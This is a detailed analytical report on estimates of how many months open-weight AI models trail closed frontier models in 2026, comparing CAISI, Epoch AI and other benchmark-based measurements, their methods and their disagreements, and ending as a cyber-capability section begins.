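GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by more than 30 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by 7 points or less on the other tests. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, yet its overall score was 199 points lower.

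Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects, attribute the large overall gap to those three tests. A simple average of the nine scores, using CAISI's weights, supports this attribution. GPT-5.5 averages 83% and V4 Pro 63%, and the three tests account for nearly 18 of the 20 points separating the models. The three tests carry half the weight because CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 the only test of abstract reasoning. CAISI itself calculates task by task, so these shares are approximate.

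The gap may still be real. Saturated tests such as PUMaC can't show a difference, so any real gap has to show up on the harder ones. But the result depends heavily on whether those three are good tests.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 999 points in February 2026. The American models gained about 200 points in those six months, or 33 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error amounts to less than a month, but a different set of tests that raised V4 Pro's score by 100 points would cut the lag from eight and a half months to about five and a half.

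GPT-5.5 has much less effect on the lag than on the score gap. If V4 Pro had come out two days earlier, before GPT-5.5 was available, its score gap to the best released model would probably have been smaller, but it would still have been level with a model from the previous August.

### DeepSeek's own results

CAISI contrasted its findings with DeepSeek's. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's data indicate that V4 Pro is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out about two months earlier.

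DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists results for V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 tests. V4 Pro scored higher on eight of them and was within two points on eight more. Its competitive programming rating was 3206, against 3168 for GPT-5.4. It was clearly behind on other tests. It scored 57.9% on a test of factual knowledge, against 75.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trailed GPT-5.4 by 7 points on a set of command-line tasks.

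DeepSeek itself wrote that its results suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", rather than two. It reported that V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate fits the release dates, since GPT-5.2 was about four and a half months old and Gemini 3 Pro about five. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), V4 Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which was also five months old.

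A week before CAISI's evaluation, The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* called this self-assessment candid and unusual for a model release. The real disagreement was therefore between DeepSeek's 3 to 6 months and CAISI's 8 months, a much smaller difference than between 2 and 8.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire, a fellow there, calls DeepSeek's range broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. Seven months is slightly outside that range.

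CAISI and DeepSeek have only two tests in common. Their results match on GPQA Diamond, at about 90% for V4 Pro and 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, but differ on SWE-bench Verified. There, DeepSeek lists 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI found 74% and 79%.

CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. Here it also found a wider gap, because V4 Pro's score was almost 7 points lower and Claude Opus 4.6's was less than 2 points lower. Some of that difference could be noise, but two testers can still disagree about the gap even when they use the same questions.

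### The dispute over CAISI's tests

Brand and Lambert objected to each of the three tests behind the gap. PortBench is private, so nobody outside CAISI can inspect the tasks or check the scoring. Keeping it private also stops developers from training on the tasks, and CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description. Until then, outsiders have to trust that PortBench measures general programming ability and not something that happens to suit American models.

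CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, and used item response theory to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set. This is a legitimate use of the method, which accounts for difficulty and so gives a model more credit for solving half of the hardest challenges than half of the easiest. But V4 Pro's entire cyber result rests on a partial run of one benchmark. If CAISI filled in the missing answers from V4 Pro's overall capability, the 32% also assumes that V4 Pro is about as good at hacking as it is at everything else.

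The objection to ARC-AGI-2 is less serious. CAISI averaged the scores across tasks, while the public leaderboard combines them differently, so the two sets of numbers are hard to compare. But CAISI scored all the models in its own table the same way.

A broader complaint is that, in its agent tests, CAISI gave every model the same basic agent program and a fixed token budget. Brand and Lambert point out that developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and that simple set-ups can badly underestimate what the models can do. Tests run this way suggested that models could not move a whole application from one programming language to another, although programmers had already used AI to move Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, from Zig to Rust, changing a million lines of code.

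CAISI tested every model with the same tools to make the comparison fair, while Brand and Lambert want to know what each model can do with the best tools available. Their question is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker will not stick to a basic agent program. But better tools would help closed models too, so it is unclear whether the gap would shrink. Brand thinks the gap is smaller than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks it is larger.

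CAISI says it committed to the whole suite of tests before it had V4 Pro's results. Committing in advance rules out trying many benchmarks and reporting only the unflattering ones, but it does not show that the suite was representative. The three tests with large gaps, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were all new to the comparison, because none was among the benchmarks NIST listed for CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025.

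CAISI had a legitimate reason to use harder tests. The best models were close to the maximum score on several of the old ones, and harder tests separate models better. But any comparison of the December and May results reflects changes in the tests as well as in the models.

CAISI did choose the benchmarks in one of its charts by result. One panel shows benchmarks from DeepSeek's report, where V4 Pro looks roughly level with American models. The other shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags, and leaves out tests such as PUMaC. The overall score includes those tests, so the eight-month estimate does not depend on the chart, but the two panels alone make the contrast look starker than it is.

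Item response theory may also be less reliable for AI models than for students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard methods were built for human exams. AI benchmarks have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, and the models' capabilities may bunch together instead of spreading out evenly. CAISI's chart used 35 models.

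When few models take the tests, it is harder to estimate how difficult each task is. The ranking of the models can still be sound, because each model attempts many tasks. NIST has tested closely related statistical methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reported that they can estimate accuracy correctly and measure uncertainty more efficiently than methods without such a statistical model. The choice of tests probably causes more error in CAISI's estimate than the formula does.

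### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's running costs with those of an American model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described V4 in the same article as at least four times cheaper than American competitors.

The two statements differ mainly because they compare V4 with different models. CAISI excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 749 in CAISI's results, close to V4 Pro's 800, so the comparison is useful to someone who needs that level of capability. But the filter removed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a company can't use CAISI's figures to work out how much it would save by switching from the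 best American model to V4 Pro.

The filter also relied on public benchmarks rather than CAISI's own capability score. V4 Pro looks stronger on those benchmarks, and the American models that match it there are more expensive.

The prices explain why the results varied so much between benchmarks. DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million tokens of new input for V4 Pro, $0.0145 per million for input it has recently processed and stored, and $3.48 per million for output. OpenAI charges $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. For a task with 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, V4 Pro costs about 21 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 12 if all the input is new. If all of it is stored, V4 Pro costs less than 4 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 5. Agents repeatedly read the same files, so much of their input is stored, which favours V4 Pro.

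CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model from looking cheap because it stopped early, but it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. CAISI also excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons, so the cost figures omit two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst against GPT-5.5.

This affects who will use the model, though not the lag. Many users would accept a model that is some months old if it were cheap enough.

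### How Epoch AI arrived at four months

Epoch AI's estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. It is a daily average of the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight one.

To test for significance, Epoch AI repeatedly took a random sample of its benchmark scores and recalculated the whole index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open-weight model that scored lower in 940 of 1,000 recalculations would therefore still count as having caught up.

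Under this rule, a gap is reported only if the data can establish it. But the rule consistently favours open-weight models, especially when the data are poor. A model with few benchmark results has an uncertain score, which makes it harder to show that an older closed model was better, so less testing can produce a shorter estimated lag. Under the stricter rule, which requires a higher estimated score, the average lag is six months, only two months less than CAISI's figure.

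The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI compared this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out eight and a half months apart, so by this comparison the lag looks closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than to Epoch AI's own estimate of four.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gave only the first reason when it was published on 29 May, and Epoch AI added the second to the page later. The second reason matters here because PortBench, where V4 Pro did so badly, is private.

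### Kimi K2.6 and a difference of 1.6 points

DeepSeek V4 Pro is in Epoch AI's data but has no ECI score, so it did not affect the four-month estimate. The leading open-weight model in the index was Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April and which scored 151.60. McGuire judged the two models comparable on most public benchmarks.

The simple formula gives K2.6 a lag of five months, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score at least as high. A slightly lower score would give a very different lag.

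| Score for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 151.60 (actual) | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.45 (18 November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| 150.20 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.21 (7 October 2025) | 6.4 months |
| 150.00 | GPT-5, 150.00 (7 August 2025) | 8.4 months |

The lag jumps because the best closed score barely moved between August and November 2025. GPT-5 Pro added only 0.21 points to GPT-5's score, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record by more than 3 points. The lag for an open-weight model that scores just below GPT-5 includes that whole period, while the lag for one that scores just above GPT-5 Pro does not.

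A few closed models have no ECI score, including Grok 4 Heavy (July 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025). If either would have scored above 151.60, K2.6's lag would be around nine months.

A margin of 1.6 points is far too small to rely on. These are the ranges Epoch AI gives for the four models.

| Model | ECI score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 148.44 to 159.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 150.79 to 161.36 |
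| GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 | 146.92 to 157.69 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 146.38 to 157.62 |

At the bottom of its range, K2.6 would be level with GPT-5 at best and its lag would be over eight months. At the top, it would have beaten every closed model available on the day it came out. Taken alone, the range exaggerates the uncertainty in the lag, because the errors in different models' scores are partly shared. If Epoch AI has misjudged how hard a benchmark is, the scores of many models move together and the differences between them change less. Epoch AI therefore compares models within each recalculation instead of checking whether their ranges overlap.

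Even so, revisions to the index have been larger than 1.6 points. Between the October 2025 and May 2026 versions, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.2 to 147.3, and the score of DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 rose from 139.6 to 142.2. GPT-5 stayed at 150 because Epoch AI uses it to set the scale. If K2.6's score were revised by as much as o3's or R1's, its lag could change by three months even if no one released a new model.

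Luck may also have helped K2.6 reach the top. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent study that shares its title with Epoch AI's 2024 report, points out that the first model to cross a threshold is likely to be one whose score came out a little too high. Closed models also benefit from this, perhaps more so because testers usually run more of them.

Epoch AI's 5% rule can shorten K2.6's lag further. If K2.6 counts as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.19, its lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released better models, and comes to about two and a half months. K2.6's estimated score can therefore put it two and a half or five months behind, depending on the rule. If its true score is slightly lower, the lag can exceed eight months.

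CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four are therefore compatible with almost the same view of how good the best open-weight models are. Saying that such a model is "about as good as GPT-5" is safer than stating its lag in months. CAISI's tests are harder and partly private, which is still a reason to prefer a longer estimate for work such as hacking or large programming projects, where V4 Pro was well behind. For questions like those on GPQA Diamond, eight months is probably too long.

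### Whether the lag was growing

Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a gap that widens over time, but they read Epoch AI's index as showing a lag that had stayed between 3 and 7 months since DeepSeek released R1.

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was about three months. The evidence for this is weak. The October figure averaged over scores from 2023 onwards and the May figure averaged over days in 2026, so both the method and the period changed. The average score gap rose from 7 points to 8, but 8 is well within the October interval of 0 to 14.

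In February, before either estimate came out, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) put the lag at about six months and called it steady. Lambert had expected it to grow, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had far more money, computing power and user data than the open developers. One possible reason it had not grown is that each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a big advantage in resources produces only a small lead.

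Lambert thought the lag would most likely be 6 to 9 months, but warned against relying on any average of many tests, since it can hide one dramatically different result. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on PUMaC but trailed it by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and a government worried about hacking would learn more from that gap than from the average.

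## How the choice of benchmark changes the answer

In May 2026, CAISI and Epoch AI used different tests and different rules for deciding when one model had caught up with another, so comparing their figures can't show how much the choice of tests matters. Other researchers that year applied one rule to many benchmarks and found that changing the tests alone can roughly double the lag.

### Private tests give longer lags

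*How far behind are open models?*, by Håvard Tveit Ihle (who runs the WeirdML test) and colleagues, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, it measures the time between the first closed model reaching that level and the first open-weight model doing so. The most recent lags were roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

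Each of the study's roughly 110 data points is the time it took for an open-weight model to match a level first reached by a closed model. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If o1-preview was the first model to reach a level and R1 was the first open-weight model to match it, the pair adds a data point of 4.3 months. The pair adds only one per benchmark, even if R1 passed several such levels at once.

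The study uses what it calls a backward-looking lag, dated to the release of the open-weight model, so the 4.3 months count towards January 2025. A forward-looking lag, dated to the closed model's release, would count towards September 2024. It would cover what governments usually want to know, which is how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. But only the fastest catch-ups to recent closed models have happened so far, and averaging those would always make the latest lags look too short. Backward dating avoids this bias, so figures for different years are comparable.

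The study also gives some results that look wrong. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 in January 2026, when Grok 4, a closed model that scored higher, came out only in July 2025. The authors replied that K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind, but that it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months, and the study counts that time too.

Another reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro officially scored 40% on the same test. It would pass levels that closed models first reached in November 2025, a lag of five months, and lower levels that Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro reached first, a lag of eight or nine months. The simple formula would give only the five-month lag. Ihle's figures should therefore be higher than release-day lags even on identical tests. This doesn't explain the difference between public and private tests, because Ihle uses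 the same method for both.

The authors also had to reject many possible data points. No benchmark covers every model, so the measured lag is too long if the testers skipped the first open-weight model to reach a level, and too short if they skipped the first closed one. For each level, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would have changed the lag much, and the authors rejected the point if so. They overruled Claude in several cases, always to keep a point it had marked for rejection. They published the data and the reasons, so anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation.

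There is little recent evidence from the private tests. A commenter pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. The analysis leaves out CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores, which might have filled the gap, because CAISI ran the test differently. CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 63%, while the official score was about 69%.

### Why the private lag is longer

Ihle's team suspects that open-weight developers train for public tests, or don't fully remove the test questions from their training data. That is plausible, but the two groups of tests also differ in content. The public group includes old exam-style tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The private group includes research mathematics, visual puzzles and long software tasks. Reasoning tests had the longest lag of any category, but all three are private, so the lag could be due to either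 the hidden questions or the kind of task. A cleaner experiment would compare results on public and hidden questions from the same benchmark.

Some of the extra months may come from flaws in the private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Anyone who tests a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles sends them to the developer's servers. Both could raise closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag. Testers who want to keep questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals.

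Developers themselves supplied many of the public scores on MMLU and GSM8K. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, every data point depends on an open-weight score that the authors added by hand from public or developers' own reports. The authors found in an audit that a single independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three in each group.

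The longer lag on private benchmarks is probably real, since CAISI's PortBench also shows open-weight models well behind. But 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high for the abilities these tests measure. The paper also suggests, in what it labels speculation, that the lag on real work is longer still because closed developers have more customers to learn from.

In both groups of tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. AISI had found the same turning point with other data, and the two results together are more credible than either alone.

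### The closed model to match matters as much as the test

RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, reports in *Open and Closed* (2026) how long open developers took to match closed models on individual tests. They took 18 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU and 13 months on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They matched GPT-4o on HumanEval in two months. The choice of test therefore changed the lag behind GPT-4 by five months, less than the 11-month difference between the two closed models on HumanEval.

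RedMonk found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by three months on GPQA Diamond and one month on SWE-bench Verified. Both estimates are probably too short. RedMonk relied mostly on developers' own scores and left out newer, harder tests because they had too little history to show a trend.

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, used different tests and a different target for each of their three eras. They measured how long open-weight developers took to match the first important closed model of each era, averaging four tests in the first and third eras. Most of the scores came from their own runs.

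| Era and some of its tests | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling: GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 17 months |
| Reasoning: AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | R1 update (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agents: Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |
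| Agents: same tests | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |

The 17 months are counted from March 2023, when OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to programmers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era and call the pattern "remarkably consistent".

Three observations are very few for a trend, and the last depends on which closed model is the target. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the account's own tests, but the account starts the third era with Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the lag falls by less than a third from the second era to the third. The first lag may also be too long. The account goes from Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and skips Llama 3 70B, which came out in April and had beaten even a version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. Llama 3 70B may well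 have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo before Llama 3.1 405B did.

The halving also describes how fast competitors copy a breakthrough, not how far they trail the leader. By the time the R1 update matched o1-preview, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Three answers for GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The table compares its developer's claim with two independent results.

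| Source | What it covers | Closed model at a similar level | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Under 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Agents, coding, science, general knowledge | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |

Z.ai's own tests gave its claim some support. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 scored 74.4%, one point behind Opus 4.8, on FrontierSWE, a set of large engineering projects. *How far behind is open-source AI?* bases its 3.4-month figure on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index.

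CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) disputes the coding claim. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, about 18 points below what CAISI had found for Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 was only about 4 points. This pattern could come from training on public test material, or from a real weakness at rewriting whole programs, which PortBench requires and SWE-bench Verified does not.

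CAISI's result is also less certain than a single date suggests. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, from August 2025, so GLM-5.2 appears to be four months of American progress ahead of V4 Pro. But the two models score within about 2 points of each other on each of the seven software, science and mathematics tests given to both. GLM-5.2 leads by 7 points on a set of hacking challenges, but CAISI only estimated V4 Pro's score there. CAISI had also changed its tests by July, which may account for some of the four months. The July results include ExploitBench, a new cyber test, and leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

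### Kimi K3 on three indexes

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the company's own results suggested that the model had nearly caught up with closed models. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agents, and that none tests long documents, cyber skills or advanced mathematics.

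The same article calculates K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. The two ends of each range come from the release dates of the closed models just above and just below K3.

The indexes measure different strengths. Agent and coding tests made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was strong at both. The ECI calculation included FrontierMath, on which K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. K3's preliminary ECI score was based on few tests and had a 90% confidence interval of more than 4 points, so the ECI lag could change by a month or more as results came in.

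*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a third index and found that K3 was 95 days behind, or about three months, which is between the other two figures. That count ends on the day Moonshot published the weights, which may have been later than the announcement.

### Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days or 16 months

Among individual models, estimates differ most for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release on 23 July 2024. Epoch AI put it 16 months behind, as Time reported that year.

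Raschka's chart starts in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, 71 days before Llama's release. If the calculation ignored earlier closed models, 71 days would be the longest lag it could give for Llama. The table shows how much an earlier start could change the lag.

| Starting point | Date | Days until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 9 April 2024 | 105 |
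| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 141 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 497 |

Claude 3 Opus is a serious candidate for a closed model that had matched Llama 3.1 405B before Llama's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that Opus scored at least as high on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index as DeepSeek V3, which beat every earlier open-weight model, including Llama. Llama's lag on that index was therefore at least 141 days. GPT-4 Turbo is a less likely candidate because Epoch AI gives its April version 127.6 points on the ECI, below Llama's 129.1, though the ranges for the two scores overlap.

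The chart's start date may account for up to 70 days of the difference if Raschka's index ranks Claude 3 Opus above Llama, and for none of it otherwise. In either case, more than eleven months would remain, because Raschka measured Llama's own lag, while Epoch AI measured how long it took for an open-weight model to match GPT-4.

The 17-month lag in Cloutier and colleagues' first era also ends with Llama 3.1 405B, but it starts from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same release can therefore support a correctly calculated lag of 2, 16 or 17 months.

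### Which way each cause pushes

| Cause | Usual effect on the estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight developers train more on test material | Shorter |
| The test is saturated | Shorter or longer, depending on the matching rule |
| An index changes its tests and rescores old models | Shorter or longer |
| Agent tasks replace exam questions | Often longer |
| Models may use as many tokens as they like | Shorter, if open-weight models need more |
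| Testers run the weights on poor software or hardware | Longer |
| The estimate leaves out unreleased closed models | Shorter or unchanged |
| Developers distil closed models | Shorter, in reality as well as on tests |

Saturation always hides score gaps, but its effect on the lag depends on how the lag is calculated. Suppose closed models reached 97% on a mathematics test in January 2025 and have stayed there because the remaining questions are faulty. An open-weight model released in December 2026 also scores 97%. The simple formula matches it with the model from January 2025 and gives a lag of 23 months, even if the new model is far better at harder mathematics. Epoch AI's May 2026 rule gives a lag of zero, because no closed model is significantly better on this test.

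An index avoids saturation by replacing its tests, but that makes old scores hard to interpret. By November, Artificial Analysis had dropped five of the nine tests in its June 2026 index and replaced the other four with revised versions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Few older models have scores on the new version of the index. At the start of November, Raschka (2026) found total scores for only 15 of the 110 models in his online gallery of model designs.

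Scoring old models on a newer version of a benchmark can change their estimated lag. On version 4.1, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, the longest lag in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. On the ECI, it was about three and a half months behind. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests from the period, it almost matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The 9.8-month estimate is the least reliable of these because version 4.1 is less reliable for older models.

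The evidence on agent tasks is mixed. AISI found a longer lag on METR's long tasks than on ordinary benchmarks, and PortBench is also an agent test. But Kimi K3 looked closest to the frontier on an index with many agent tests and furthest in mathematics. Cloutier and colleagues say K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own agent tests, though they still prefer Fable for daily work. The lag may depend more on whether developers can practise on a test than on whether the test involves agents.

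Token budgets matter because models can improve their answers by reasoning for longer. Artificial Analysis lets a reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives 51 points for GLM-5.2, 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, each at a very high effort setting. Allowing this much reasoning is fair for measuring what a model can do however many tokens it uses, but it favours a model that needs many more tokens to reach the same score.

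CAISI caps the total instead. Its PortBench budget is 1 million weighted tokens, where

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × distinct input + 0.02 × total input

An agent might read 1 million distinct tokens, reread them until its total input reaches 10 million, and write 300,000, for a total of 730,000 weighted tokens. A second agent that read the same amount but wrote 600,000 would need 1.03 million weighted tokens, so it would hit the cap before finishing, even if its final program would have been just as good. The article on Kimi K3 judges that Chinese models use tokens less efficiently than American ones. If so, CAISI's cap would make its lags longer than those from tests without one.

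Testers also have to choose how to run the models. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which seems to be the version Z.ai offers to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. For the closed models, CAISI turned off the outer layer of safeguards that blocks some requests, so its results may be better than ordinary customers would get. That is right for measuring capability, but it can make the measured lag larger than the lag behind products people can actually use.

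Counting an unreleased closed model changes the lag only if that model was the first to reach the open-weight model's level. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Counting it would not change K3's ECI lag, because OpenAI had reached K3's level in February. It could change the lag for Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model that Raschka matches with Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. If so, counting from April would make Ergo's lag two months longer.

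Unlike the other causes, distillation can make an open-weight model better, which really does shorten the lag. It distorts the estimate only if the copied skills are narrow and are the ones the benchmark tests. The K3 article notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. It suggests distillation as one of several reasons, another being that catching up is easier than leading. If distillation is important, lags could grow once closed developers find ways to stop it.

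### The position in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models in Raschka's comparison with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model came out. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. By this measure, Chinese open-weight developers were about three months ahead of American ones.

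Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which applies item response theory to keep one scale over time, avoiding the problem of an index that changes its tests every few months. But the index covers general capability, and Artificial Analysis measures cyber defence separately, so K3.1 Pro could be much more than 93 days behind at finding software flaws. The index also ignores cost. It shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, however many tokens that takes, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Raschka gives no margin of error for the lags and acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

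The December figures also allow a rough check on a forecast. In July, the article on Kimi K3 extended the trend in ECI scores to predict that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are as close as the article estimates, the predicted lag was too long. The lag may be longer on the ECI, however, because K3 also looked further behind on the ECI than on Raschka's index.

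### What to ask of a lag figure

- Which open-weight model matched which closed model, and when did each come out? If a figure comes without names and dates, it is probably an average or a trend, and a reader can't check it against a particular release.
- Does the figure describe the newest model on its release day, the position today, or the wait for an open-weight model as good as some older one? Only the last says how much time a government had after a particular closed model appeared.
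- What would happen if the open-weight model had scored slightly lower? If the matching closed model would change from one released in November to one released in August, the figure needs a range of at least three months.
- Could the developers see the questions, and who ran the tests? A developer's own score on a public test is weak evidence for a short lag. A long lag on a private test is more convincing if the tester also reproduced some of the developer's results.
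- Does the test resemble the capability that the decision is about? A lag in office work or school mathematics is a poor guide to how soon people will be able to download a model that can break into a computer network.

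## Cyber capabilities and release decisions in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's own researchers, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to acquire this ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured.

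Officials were now worried about cyber capabilities in particular, and the average lag across mathematics, science and coding was not a reliable guide to when people would be able to download a model that had them. CAISI placed Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 about six months behind closed models overall but about four months behind in cyber. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber than in general capability, with an average of four months for general capability in early 2026 and 6 to 7 months for cyber in October.

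Score gaps have the same problem. *Model Panic*, an essay from the free-market think tank R Street, describes GLM-5.2 as within one percentage point of leading American models. That may be fair for some general tests, but on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

### Three measurements of the cyber lag

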